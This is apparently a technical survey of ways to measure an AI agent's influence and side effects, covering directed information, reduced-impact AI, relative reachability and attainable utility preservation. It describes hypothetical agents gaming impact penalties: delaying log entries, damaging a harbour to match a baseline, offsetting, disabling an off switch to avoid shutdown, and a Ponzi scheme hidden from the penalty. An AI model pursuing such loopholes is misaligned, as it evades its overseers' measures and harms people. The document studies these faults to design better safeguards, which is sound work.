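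Tsur and colleagues show that if the two sequences make up the whole system, the backward part equals the average gap, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between conditioning on the actions and intervening on them. It therefore measures false credit in bits. For the copier, seeing the agent show heads makes it certain that the coin landed heads, while forcing the agent to show heads leaves the chance at a half, a gap of 1 bit. Without feedback, the backward part is zero, and *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) points out that mutual information and directed information are then equal.

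Directed information does not correct missed control, though. The heating agent can be put into the same form, with the weather first, then the heater, then the temperature. The forward part is then just the mutual information with the weather known, which was 0.47 bits at 90% compensation and zero at perfect compensation.

The name can mislead, because Raginsky extends the term to arbitrary sets of variables by defining it as the gap between conditioning and intervening. When two variables share a common cause, his quantity is positive in both directions. For the practice account it is 0.32 bits each way, although neither the purchase nor the price affects the other. A large value of his quantity means that conditioning is misleading, so interpreting it as influence would repeat the original mistake.

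### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use the two halves of the conservation law to describe agents. An agent's *plasticity* is the largest directed information from its observations to its actions over a chosen set of environments. Its *empowerment* is the largest directed information from its actions to its observations over a chosen set of policies. The coin copier is one agent in one environment, so there is nothing to maximise over, and it has a plasticity of 1 bit and an empowerment of zero.

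In this formalism, an agent is a rule that turns the history into the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns the history into the next observation. The two are interchangeable, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob, measured in bits, is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

Massey's definition requires two sequences of equal length that both begin at the first time step. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any two windows, so that it can measure, for example, how much one week's actions affected the next week's observations. They prove that the conservation law still holds: plasticity and empowerment add up to a single quantity of mutual information. For one agent in one environment, over the same pair of windows, their sum therefore cannot exceed the number of bits that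 the lower-capacity stream can carry, so a high value of one limits the other.

Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n, each with a light and a lever. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin decides. In room 0 the mouse can learn about the coin but controls nothing, while in room n it controls the light completely and learns nothing. A penalty on total mutual information couldn't distinguish a mouse that responds to every change of the light in room 0 from one that controls the light in room n, but splitting the information into learning and control can. This trade-off between learning and control applies only within a single period, since an agent can learn in one period and act in the next.

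An influence measure that borrows these definitions gives zero plasticity to an agent in a fully deterministic environment, even if the agent copies everything it sees, because the environment could not have turned out otherwise. The definitions also assume that the agent and environment share nothing except their recorded history. This excludes hidden common causes, but real logs may not satisfy the assumption. Abel and colleagues condition on everything before the window to remove common causes in the earlier history, and they leave a full causal account to further work.

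### Where time order goes wrong

Directed information uses the time order of the variables to assign a direction to the dependence between them. This is a reasonable starting point because effects don't precede their causes. But an earlier variable doesn't necessarily cause a later one, and the timestamps in a log can be wrong.

*Hidden common causes.* Suppose the umbrella agent packs its umbrella the evening before, after looking at a barometer. If the frequencies are unchanged, the measure now assigns all 0.46 bits to the direction from umbrella to rain, because the umbrella comes first. Recording the barometer reading and conditioning on it would fix this, since the umbrella gives no further information about the weather once the reading is known. Tsur and colleagues describe a version of directed information that conditions on a third sequence in this way, and they note that Granger causality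 is always relative to the set of variables observed. However, if the third sequence lies between the action and the outcome, conditioning on it removes real influence from the measure, as it did with the newswire.

Tsur and colleagues give an example in which one sequence is a run of fair coin flips and each symbol of another sequence equals the next flip. Suppose a coin is flipped daily and an agent announces each flip a day ahead. Over 100 days, the measured flow is 99 bits from the agent to the coin and zero from the coin to the agent. But if the agent was reading from a list that also determined the flips, it did not influence them.

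The order of the variables matters when other people predict the agent. If traders know that it buys every Monday, they may buy on Friday, and the price rises before the purchase. If the variables are ordered by time, Monday's purchase has no influence on Friday's price, which is correct for that one act. But the agent's policy was in place before Friday, and a different policy would have produced a different price. The designer has to decide whether the node for the agent's choice represents the act or the policy, because the policy comes before Friday's price and the act comes after it.

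Recording an event late can put the variables in the wrong order. A data vendor might timestamp the overnight news at noon, when it enters the database, though the agent read it at 8:00. A designer who trusts the timestamps will place the news after the purchase, not adjust for it, and report 0.64 for the practice account. The opposite error occurs if the system logs a purchase only on confirmation. If an order goes in at 9:00, the price moves at 9:01, and the confirmation arrives at 9:02, the price seems to have moved before the purchase. An agent that could delay its own log entries could lower its measured influence this way.

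When a log lumps events into one time step, the result depends on the order the formula assumes within that step. Suppose each row covers one day and records a coin flip and the agent's copy of it. The agent's measured influence is one bit if the formula puts the action first, and zero if it puts the coin first. Transfer entropy, which ignores dependence within a row, is zero in both directions. Tsur and colleagues split the dependence into forward, backward and *instantaneous* parts, which here are 0, 0 and 1 bit. This split seems the most honest way to report a coarse log, because it shows how much of the dependence can't be assigned a direction from the timestamps. Shorter time steps shrink the instantaneous part.

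### Inferring the order from the data

Can the probabilities supply the order after all? Sometimes, with more columns and some assumptions.

Suppose the newswire's tone also depends on which of two editors is on duty. In the forward chain, the agent and the editor affect the tone separately, so the editor and the agent's purchases will be uncorrelated in the log. Under the common cause or the reverse chain, the editor affects the tone and the tone affects the agent, so they will be correlated. Adding a column for the editor to the log therefore distinguishes the forward chain, where the agent's influence is 0.64, from the other two orderings, where it is zero.

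That inference relies on faithfulness, the assumption that influences don't cancel exactly, which Kennaway's controllers violate by design. It also requires that no hidden variable affects both the agent and the newswire. If a tip reached both, the editor would still be uncorrelated with the purchases, but the agent's influence would be zero.

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that Pearl's methods start with variables somebody has already chosen, a third assumption that usually goes unnoticed. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may then reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possible outcomes and considers every variable that could be defined on it.

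His basic object, a factored set, is a set of outcomes together with some *factors*. Each factor sorts the outcomes into groups, and any choice of one group from each factor leaves exactly one outcome. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors. He proves that orthogonal variables are independent under every probability distribution that the factored set allows.

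These definitions can sometimes order just two correlated variables, which Pearl's methods cannot do from observations alone. Suppose an agent posts a share tip on some days (A) and the price rises on some days (X). We made up these numbers:

| | Price rises | Price doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 24 | 6 |
| No tip | 14 | 56 |

A mismatch M is a tip without a rise or a rise without a tip. Mismatches occur on 6 of the 30 days with a tip and 14 of the 70 without, which is 20% in both cases, so M is independent of A. M isn't independent of X, because mismatches occur on 37% of the days with a rise and 10% of the days without one. Suppose A and M are independent because they are orthogonal, meaning that they share no factors. X and M together determine A, so every factor in A's history must be in X's history or M's. Since A and M share no factors, all of A's factors must be in X's history,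 and therefore A is before X.

The result depends entirely on that assumption. An agent that watches the price first, and then posts a tip on 63% of the days with a rise and 10% of the others, would produce the same table. A and M would then be independent only because the percentages happened to have those values. Garrabrant's theorem doesn't exclude this, since it concerns independence across all distributions and a log comes from only one.

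Such accidents happen in the practice account, where the mismatch rate is 18% whether we group the days by purchase or by price, so M is independent of both. The argument would then imply both that A comes before X and that X comes before A. It would also imply that M has no factors, which is impossible for something that varies. Both independences arise because good and bad news happen to be equally common, so neither is structural.

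Four yes-or-no variables produce 16 possible outcomes, and a set of 16 outcomes has about 182 billion factorisations, by Garrabrant's count. Trying them all is therefore an impractical way to find the order of an AI system's variables.

A designer who can safely take over the trading agent's action can choose among the three graphs much more easily. If a coin flip decides whether to buy on each of 40 days, the difference in price rise between days with and without a purchase has a standard error of about 0.16, so a true difference of 0.64 would be easy to distinguish from zero.

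## Comparing the world with the AI switched on and switched off

Armstrong and Levinstein let chance decide whether an AI starts at all, much as a coin flip can be used to test whether a single purchase moves a price. The start signal travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and starts the AI, and ¬X ("not X") for the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. We follow their notation here, so X no longer stands for an outcome, and V stands for the variables that the designer wants left alone. The AI's impact is the difference between the world given X and the world given ¬X.

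People who have built an AI want it to run, so it helps that the chance of ¬X can be tiny, since P(V | ¬X) doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is. But the chance can't be zero, or the comparison would be undefined, as it was for the agent that always logs a purchase. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box, mainly to hide whether it is running. If outsiders could see that it was on, the news would change the world before the AI had done anything.

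Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this type of baseline "initial inaction". They point out that an AI that has already changed something can lower its penalty by reversing the change, even if people have come to rely on it. Baselines that reset at each action are meant to avoid this problem.

### How to measure the difference

The two worlds will always differ in fine detail. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many trivial events could have changed the result. They therefore compare probabilities. The AI couldn't have predicted the effect of the apricots, so Alice's chance of winning is about the same given X and given ¬X.

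Their first measure uses millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the full list of values in a possible world w, then

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The variables must be numerous and varied enough that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. Variables tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity use, have to be left out. The whole county's electricity use would be acceptable if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation.

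Taken literally, this formula is weak because it compares the probabilities of complete lists. Suppose 20 variables behave like independent fair coins when the AI is off. Every complete list then has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI fixes ten of the variables, each list that remains possible has a probability of about 0.001, so R is only about 0.001 even though the AI fully controls half the variables. Comparing the variables one at a time would give a difference of 0.5 for each of the ten. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula could work, and the examples below compare one variable at a time.

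The second measure is the importance of knowing X. If the AI has a low impact, learning that it was switched on should tell you little about anything you care about. Let 𝒰 be a large set of utility functions and ℱ a large set of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X. Then

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where the maximum is over every u′ in 𝒰 and every collection S of facts from ℱ. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI choose a class of utility functions likely to include whatever humans actually value.

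The third measure is undetectability. If no trace remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the traces would be in the state of the world at some later date, perhaps 50 years on. With g for an event at that date and b for background information from before the signal,

R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

P here belongs to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, and E′ is the real AI's estimate of what that reasoner would conclude.

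An ideal reasoner with all the data might always detect the AI. So Armstrong and Levinstein also consider revealing the data in random order and recording the proportion, R, needed before one hypothesis is expected to fit ten times better than the other. R is smallest for an AI that leaves traces everywhere, so a designer would have to reverse it, for example by subtracting it from 1, before using it in U = u − μR.

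A commenter on *Reduced impact AI*, an earlier post by Armstrong on the same approach, objected that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that the AI would also have to catch up with the light that had already left Earth. He agreed that checking a longer period would help.

### When conditioning is harmless

All these measures use ordinary conditional probability, which Armstrong and Levinstein chose over a causal supposition for the sake of simplicity.

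Let C be everything that affects V and was settled before the signal. If nothing in C affects the wire, conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same result. As with the adjustment formula, conditioning weights each value of C by P(c | X) and intervening weights it by P(c), and in this case the two weights are equal. The gas then acts as a randomizer, like the coin in a drug trial. This is a case of the general rule in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) that "doing" is the same as "seeing" once every backdoor path is blocked.

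The argument therefore depends on a physical claim about the wire, which a designer might accept too easily because the gas looks random and almost never interrupts the signal.

### A storm on the day of the launch

Suppose there is a storm on 1% of days. The wire fails in 5% of storms, perhaps because lightning disturbs the power supply, and 0.05% of the time otherwise. Out of a million launches:

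| | Wire works | Wire fails |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 9,500 | 500 |
| No storm | 989,505 | 495 |

Storms account for 500 of the 995 failures, so P(storm | ¬X) is about 0.50, while P(storm | X) is about 0.01. If the variables include storms, R is about 0.49 before the AI has done anything, and the AI cannot change the weather on its launch day.

This can happen even with a very reliable wire, because the effect depends on the ratio of the failure rates. Here the ratio is 100 to 1, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into about even odds. Making the deliberate noise rarer makes the problem worse, because accidental causes then explain a larger share of the failures. If the designers made the gas block 1% of signals and storms added the same amount of risk as before, R would fall to about 0.05, but the AI would fail to start about once in a hundred launches.

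A constant error in R would do little harm, since it would lower the score of every action equally. But storms also have effects that the AI can imitate. Suppose that 80% of storms damage the local harbour and that nothing else does unless the AI causes it. The harbour is damaged in about 40% of the worlds where the wire fails and in under 1% of those where it works and the AI does no harm. The AI can close this gap by damaging the harbour itself:

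| | Damage, AI on | Damage, AI off | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, harmless AI | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Conditioning, AI that damages the harbour in 40% of runs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Intervening, harmless AI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Intervening, AI that damages the harbour in 40% of runs | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

With conditioning, the AI can lower its penalty by wrecking the harbour. Adding storms to the list of variables doesn't solve this. If R is the largest difference for any variable on the list, the storm keeps R at 0.49, and the AI could damage the harbour in nearly 90% of runs before the harbour's difference exceeded 0.49.

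The interventional version deletes the arrow from storm to wire. The chance of a storm is then 1% under both do(X) and do(¬X), so R for the weather is zero. In the last two rows of the table, R for the harbour rises with the damage the AI causes. Some recent definitions start from interventions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats agents' actions as risks to underwrite. It counts an action as having a side effect only if do(a), compared with a no-op, changes something external, such as a ledger or database.

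A designer who prefers to keep conditioning can include the weather in the background information b, which has the same effect as adjusting for it. This helps only with causes that somebody has thought to record. It also doesn't fix the second measure, which takes the maximum over every collection of facts, including those that leave out the weather.

Interventions can also mislead an agent that remembers evidence against what it is told to assume. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, Armstrong imagines a juror who has heard a journalist mention the defendant's part in a brawl. The judge then tells the juror to assume that the defendant wasn't there. If the juror sets "brawl" to false but still remembers the journalist's remark, the best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the defendant, which would make him innocent. Similarly, an AI that evaluates do(¬X) while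 remembering that it is running would have to suppose that something else had started it. It should therefore evaluate both worlds using only what was known before the signal. Armstrong also warns that the answer depends on the direction of the causal arrows, but this is less of a worry here because a start signal doesn't cause storms.

### People's reactions to a failed start

When the wire fails, the engineers will notice. According to Armstrong's *Humans get different counterfactuals*, they might decide that such an unlikely event means their models of the world are wrong, and start behaving strangely, or they might switch the AI on anyway.

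These reactions are genuine effects of ¬X, so an intervention doesn't remove them. Suppose the AI would certainly destroy the harbour, and that after a failed start there is a 95% chance that the engineers start a replacement, which would do the same. The probability of destruction is 1 under do(X) and 0.95 under do(¬X), so R is only 0.05. This is missed control again, with the engineers hiding the AI's effect by compensating for its absence, much as the heating agent hid its effect by compensating for the weather. Measuring V before the engineers could try again would help only if the AI didn't delay the damage. (Whether an AI should treat the behaviour of similar AIs as its own influence is a separate question.)

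Armstrong's remedy is to send the signal through two gates. The first blocks it 1% of the time and the second with a tiny probability ε, and the engineers can't tell which gate blocked it. The AI uses failures at the second gate as its baseline. The engineers will assume that the first gate blocked the signal, and they will be right with a probability of about 1 − 100ε, which is 99.99% if ε is one in a million. A 1% failure isn't surprising enough to make anyone doubt physics, but it is likely enough for people to plan for it, for instance by committing in advance not to try again immediately.

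The remedy works only if the engineers keep that commitment. The baseline is still the rare kind of failure, and storms can easily account for most of those failures. Using failures at the first gate as the baseline would also reduce the share due to storms.

To deal with repeated attempts to start the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting an idea from *Acausal trade barriers*, which replaces a utility function p with p − E(p | ¬X) so that an agent gets no credit for what would have happened without it. It isn't clear how the adaptation would work, because E(p | ¬X) is the expected value of p in the same switched-off world, which still includes the engineers and their replacement AI. Subtracting it therefore leaves the replacement in the baseline.

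### Allowing an effect through a message

An AI with no impact is useless. A designer could start with a very large μ and reduce it until the AI acts, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe range in between. They look instead for ways to exempt the effects that the designer wants.

One way is to exempt the AI's output. If the AI is off, a random process produces a message in its place. The designer then compares worlds with the same message O:

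R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The aim is to stop the AI from affecting the world except through the message. The message itself is not penalised and could still be very dangerous.

*Reduced impact AI* applies this to a comet heading for Earth. Governments have built a laser that could destroy it, and they need the AI only for the coordinates. Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with noticing a problem. If a sensible message appeared although the start signal had failed, you would think that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on, not that random noise in the gas had written the message. Armstrong therefore specifies that in the switched-off world the gas produced the message. A commenter on the paper argued that the AI might still consider a bizarre explanation more likely, such as aliens controlling the gas, because the chance of random noise producing a long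 message is so small (about 1 in 10^2466 for a kilobyte). The commenter's simplest suggestion was to keep messages very short.

A graph shows another problem, which short messages don't solve. The message depends both on whether the AI is on and on where the comet is:

X → message ← comet's position → Earth's survival

Arrows from X and from the comet's position meet at the message, so conditioning on the message opens a path from X to Earth's survival. Suppose the comet could be in any of 1,000 positions, the AI can work out which, and the message is "position 7". If the AI wrote the message, the comet is at position 7 and Earth survives, but if the gas wrote it, the comet is there with probability 1/1,000. R is therefore 0.999, even though the laser receives the same instruction in both worlds. The AI gets a penalty for knowing where the comet is, and could avoid the penalty by sending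 random coordinates.

Armstrong's correction for the gas doesn't help, because it changes only the switched-off world. There are two ways to avoid the problem. If the background information already determines the comet's position for the ideal reasoner, a random "position 7" would also save Earth, so R is zero. Alternatively, the designer can intervene on the message in both worlds. The message then carries no information about the comet, and the chance of survival is 1/1,000 in both, so R is again zero. Any effect the AI has by another route would still raise R.

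### Allowing an effect through an announcement

Armstrong and Levinstein next propose conditioning on a result. Suppose we want the AI to make us rich. A year later, if our fortune has grown tenfold, we announce that the advice was good. The designer compares worlds in which we make that announcement, so a world where the AI gave us good advice has to resemble one where random advice happened to make us rich. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump" that makes a possible success more likely.

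Conditioning on a variable that the AI affects blocks the routes through that variable, but it can also introduce unintended bias. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) separates these two effects for linear models. Armstrong and Levinstein want the blocking because it exempts our new wealth and everything that follows from it. The bias, which *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) calls collider bias, arises because success depends on other things besides the AI, and the announcement is an effect of success.

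Suppose there is an economic boom half the time. Random advice makes us rich in 2% of booms and 0.2% of other years, while the AI's advice works 90% of the time in both. Given the announcement, the probability of a boom is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 0.91, if the AI was off, and 0.50 if it was on. R for the boom is about 0.41, although the AI has no effect on the economy. If it could affect the economy, it could lower R by causing booms. It could also lower R by deliberately giving bad advice in other years, so that it succeeded one-tenth as often as in booms.

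The bias disappears under one condition. Write m for the state of the economy and suppose that

P(success | X or ¬X, m) = f(X or ¬X) × g(m)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of m given success is then proportional to P(m) × g(m), because f cancels, so it is the same whether the AI was on or off. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) proves a result of this kind for clinical trials that can measure only the patients who survive. In one of its examples, cosmetic surgery raises the death rate, but only through reactions to the anaesthetic that are unrelated to a patient's general health. Comparing survivors therefore still gives the effect of the operation itself.

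One of Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestions meets the condition. The AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, or a stock is chosen at random if the AI is off, and the announcement is that the chosen stock beat all the others. A random choice succeeds one time in a thousand in any economy. If the AI always finds the best stock, or finds it equally often in booms and slumps, conditioning on the announcement creates no link between the AI and the economy. The looser goal of a tenfold fortune doesn't have this property. A designer should therefore choose a success criterion that a random choice meets equally often in all conditions, or at least one where the AI improves the odds by the same factor in all of them.

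### Two AIs and a laser

The third approach uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to deflect an asteroid with a laser. The event X starts Alice and Y starts Bob. Alice's goals are to give the correct x-coordinate and to have a low impact, counting only worlds in which Bob is off. Bob has the same goals for the y-coordinate, counting only worlds in which Alice is off. When Bob is off, the laser will miss anyway, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate with almost no impact. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so both AIs give correct coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid.

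If a random coordinate is correct once in a thousand times, the calculation for Alice is:

| | Earth saved, Alice on | Earth saved, Alice off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob off (used in Alice's penalty) | 0.001 | 0.000001 | about 0.001 |
| Bob on (almost certainly true) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Each AI's effect depends on the other AI, just as the effect of the lamp's near switch depended on the far one. The penalty is designed to measure only the case where the effect is negligible. If X and Y are independent, intervening would give the same figures as conditioning, so using do instead of conditioning does not help here.

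The method also hides unwanted effects. A commenter on *High impact from low impact*, Armstrong's original post about the laser, imagined Alice starting a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and accepting only customers who wouldn't withdraw their money before the asteroid hit. Her penalty covers only worlds where the asteroid arrives before the scheme can collapse. In the real world, Bob is on, the asteroid misses, and the customers lose their savings.

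The scheme also requires that the AIs don't find out about each other. If they are mobile robots, each will see that the other is on while having to act as if it were off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Armstrong describes a worse problem in *High impact from low impact, continued*. Alice could build a robot that gives the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only the first case, so it places no limit on the second. He suggests forbidding any output from which a superintelligent observer could work out that Bob's state matters, but he says the idea still has flaws to fix.

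## Comparing an action with doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein's on/off baseline makes one comparison for an AI's whole existence. Most later work makes a fresh comparison each time the agent acts, between its action and a *no-op*, the action that stands for doing nothing. The setting is nearly always a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states, where a state s describes everything relevant about the world at one moment
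- a set of actions a
- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s
- a reward function r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward worth less for each step of delay

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* requires the no-op to have the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

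### What the transition function takes for granted

The expression p(s′ | s, a) describes an intervention, although it is written like a conditional probability. It gives the probability that s′ follows when a happens in s, regardless of why the agent chose a, and it is defined even for actions the agent never takes. In the earlier notation it is P(s′ | s, do(a)), so evaluating the no-op doesn't require dividing by the probability that the agent chooses it, which may be zero.

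False credit and missed control therefore disappear, as long as the state includes the overnight news in the practice account example and the weather in the heater example.

But the MDP is correct in these cases only because someone has already decided which variables belong in the state, which of them come before the action, and what follows from actions nobody has tried. A designer who leaves the news out of the state and fills in p from the log will enter 0.82 and 0.18 for the chance of a price rise. Any penalty computed from that MDP will wrongly include an effect of the agent on the price, however good the formula. The penalties below all assume a correct p, which requires someone to have already worked out what the agent's actions cause.

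### Relative reachability

One way to score an action is by the options it closes off. Let reach(x, y) be the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y if it tries its best. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With b for the baseline state and |S| for the number of states, the *relative reachability* penalty is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

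This is the average loss of reachability over all states. As before, the agent's total reward is r − μd, where μ is the weight on impact.

Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. We ignore delay by setting γ to 1. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four states. If it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so d = (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so d = 0.75. An older, simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It is 1 in both cases, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the other.

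The relative reachability penalty still isn't proportional to the damage. With a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking the first is 0.5, slightly more than the penalty for breaking the other ninety-nine combined. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests weighting some states more heavily than others, possibly with weights learned from human feedback, which could correct the imbalance.

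Empowerment, the measure of control from the work on directed information, does not serve the same purpose, because it measures how much the agent can control, not which states it can reach. If the agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same even though the sushi would be gone.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals in place of states. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions, and Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and pursued only goal i afterwards. The penalty is the total change in these values relative to the no-op, divided by their total under the no-op:

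R(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, no-op)

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to keep flowers in the left vase, to keep flowers in the right vase, and to build shelves. We made up the values:

| | Left vase | Right vase | Shelves | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Break the left vase | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8/20 = 0.4 |
| Buy a toolkit | 8 | 8 | 10 | 6/20 = 0.3 |

If each act is worth 0.35 to the agent's task and μ is 1, the agent buys the toolkit (0.05) but leaves the vase alone (−0.05).

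The toolkit incurs a penalty because the formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want gains counted because an agent that avoids a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. However, the formula also penalizes improvements that people would welcome.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, because they thought that an agent's ability to achieve one goal usually goes with its ability to achieve others. For example, someone who has gone hiking is further from the airport, which makes any goal that requires being there harder to achieve.

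Both penalties measure the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out this limitation and puts a constraint on harm to the person being cared for ahead of the agent's own objective. An agent's options are often a fair proxy for other people's, since a broken vase, for example, is no longer usable by anyone, but they are less reliable for someone whose interests are unrelated to any of the auxiliary goals.

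### Three versions of doing nothing

**The starting state.** The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, which means comparing two times instead of two actions. Only the initial state counts as settled, so the measure penalizes the agent for every later change, whatever caused it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates the resulting fault, called *interference*, with a conveyor-belt restaurant. A dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

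The **never having acted** baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. It holds fixed the initial state and anything that would have happened anyway, but not the agent's past actions, so their effects count at every later step. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. It can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. This is called *offsetting*, and the on/off baseline has the same fault.

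Naiff and Goel note that this baseline calls for counterfactual reasoning, because the agent has in fact acted. A transition function alone isn't enough for that. Suppose wind breaks a vase on one day in ten, whatever the agent does. If the designer samples the weather separately for the baseline, the vase is intact there nine times in ten. On a windy day, relative reachability therefore penalizes the agent 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for damage it didn't cause. The agent could avoid this penalty by shutting the window, so it again has a reason to interfere. The comparison should use the same wind in both worlds, which requires a model of how each outcome depends on chance as well as on the action.

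*Stepwise inaction* compares the agent's latest action with a no-op in its place. Both cases start from the same state, which includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the agent is penalized for each effect only once. However, delayed effects can go unpenalized. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline.

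Attainable utility preservation has a version of this problem, because Q_i measures how well the agent would do if it pursued goal i from the next step onwards. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, with one auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now gives a Q_i of 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step gives γ/(1 − γ), because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, but comparing disabling the switch with actually being shut down would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996.

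The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates the action followed by a series of no-ops, simulates no-ops all the way through, and compares the two. This comparison detects the falling vase. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where it fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the no-op baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has nothing to gain by closing the door behind it.

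To compare the baselines, we give the presence of one item a value of 0.5 per step, which is what relative reachability gives for a single breakable object, and count changes in both directions. The totals cover ten steps, and stepwise inaction uses rollouts:

| What happens | Starting state | Never having acted | Not acting from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer eats the sushi | 5 | 0 | 0 |
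| The agent saves the vase on the belt | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| The agent saves the vase, then puts it back | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent leaves the door open and the wind breaks the vase | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| The agent opens the door and closes it behind it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show a worse problem with stepwise inaction than the original example does. When the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent loses a second 0.5 by closing the door, so it has an incentive to leave the door open.

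*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* favoured the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, recommended a baseline in which the agent never acted, because of the door example. They also defined interference formally, as occurring when some policy scores better than the baseline policy with the task reward set to zero. Their method rewards the agent for being able to complete only those possible future tasks that would have been achievable by default. In a deterministic world, they prove that this method doesn't reward interference, and it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise that restarts the baseline periodically, so that the agent undoes short-term effects such as an open door but leaves older changes alone.

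The no-op can also be a poor baseline. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, which would spill coffee over the passengers anyway, so an agent that spills the coffee while driving has made no difference compared with the no-op. Steering along the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a more general baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. This works only if the human is ready to take over.

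### Tests of these penalties

The original experiments used gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of penalty and baseline, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as desired, and 0 means it did not. On the restaurant task, the agent scored 0.8 with no penalty and 0 with relative reachability measured against the starting state. On the vase task, it scored 0.98 with no penalty and 0 with discounted relative reachability measured against what would have happened if it had never acted. The penalty therefore caused the harm in both cases. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent did well on both tasks.

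These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. The agent had a perfect model of what the no-op would lead to, and the researchers chose whichever of eight μ values gave the best true performance. A designer who could measure true performance would need an impact penalty much less.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each built to expose one fault, and drew 30 random auxiliary goals for each trial. The planning agents had perfect models.

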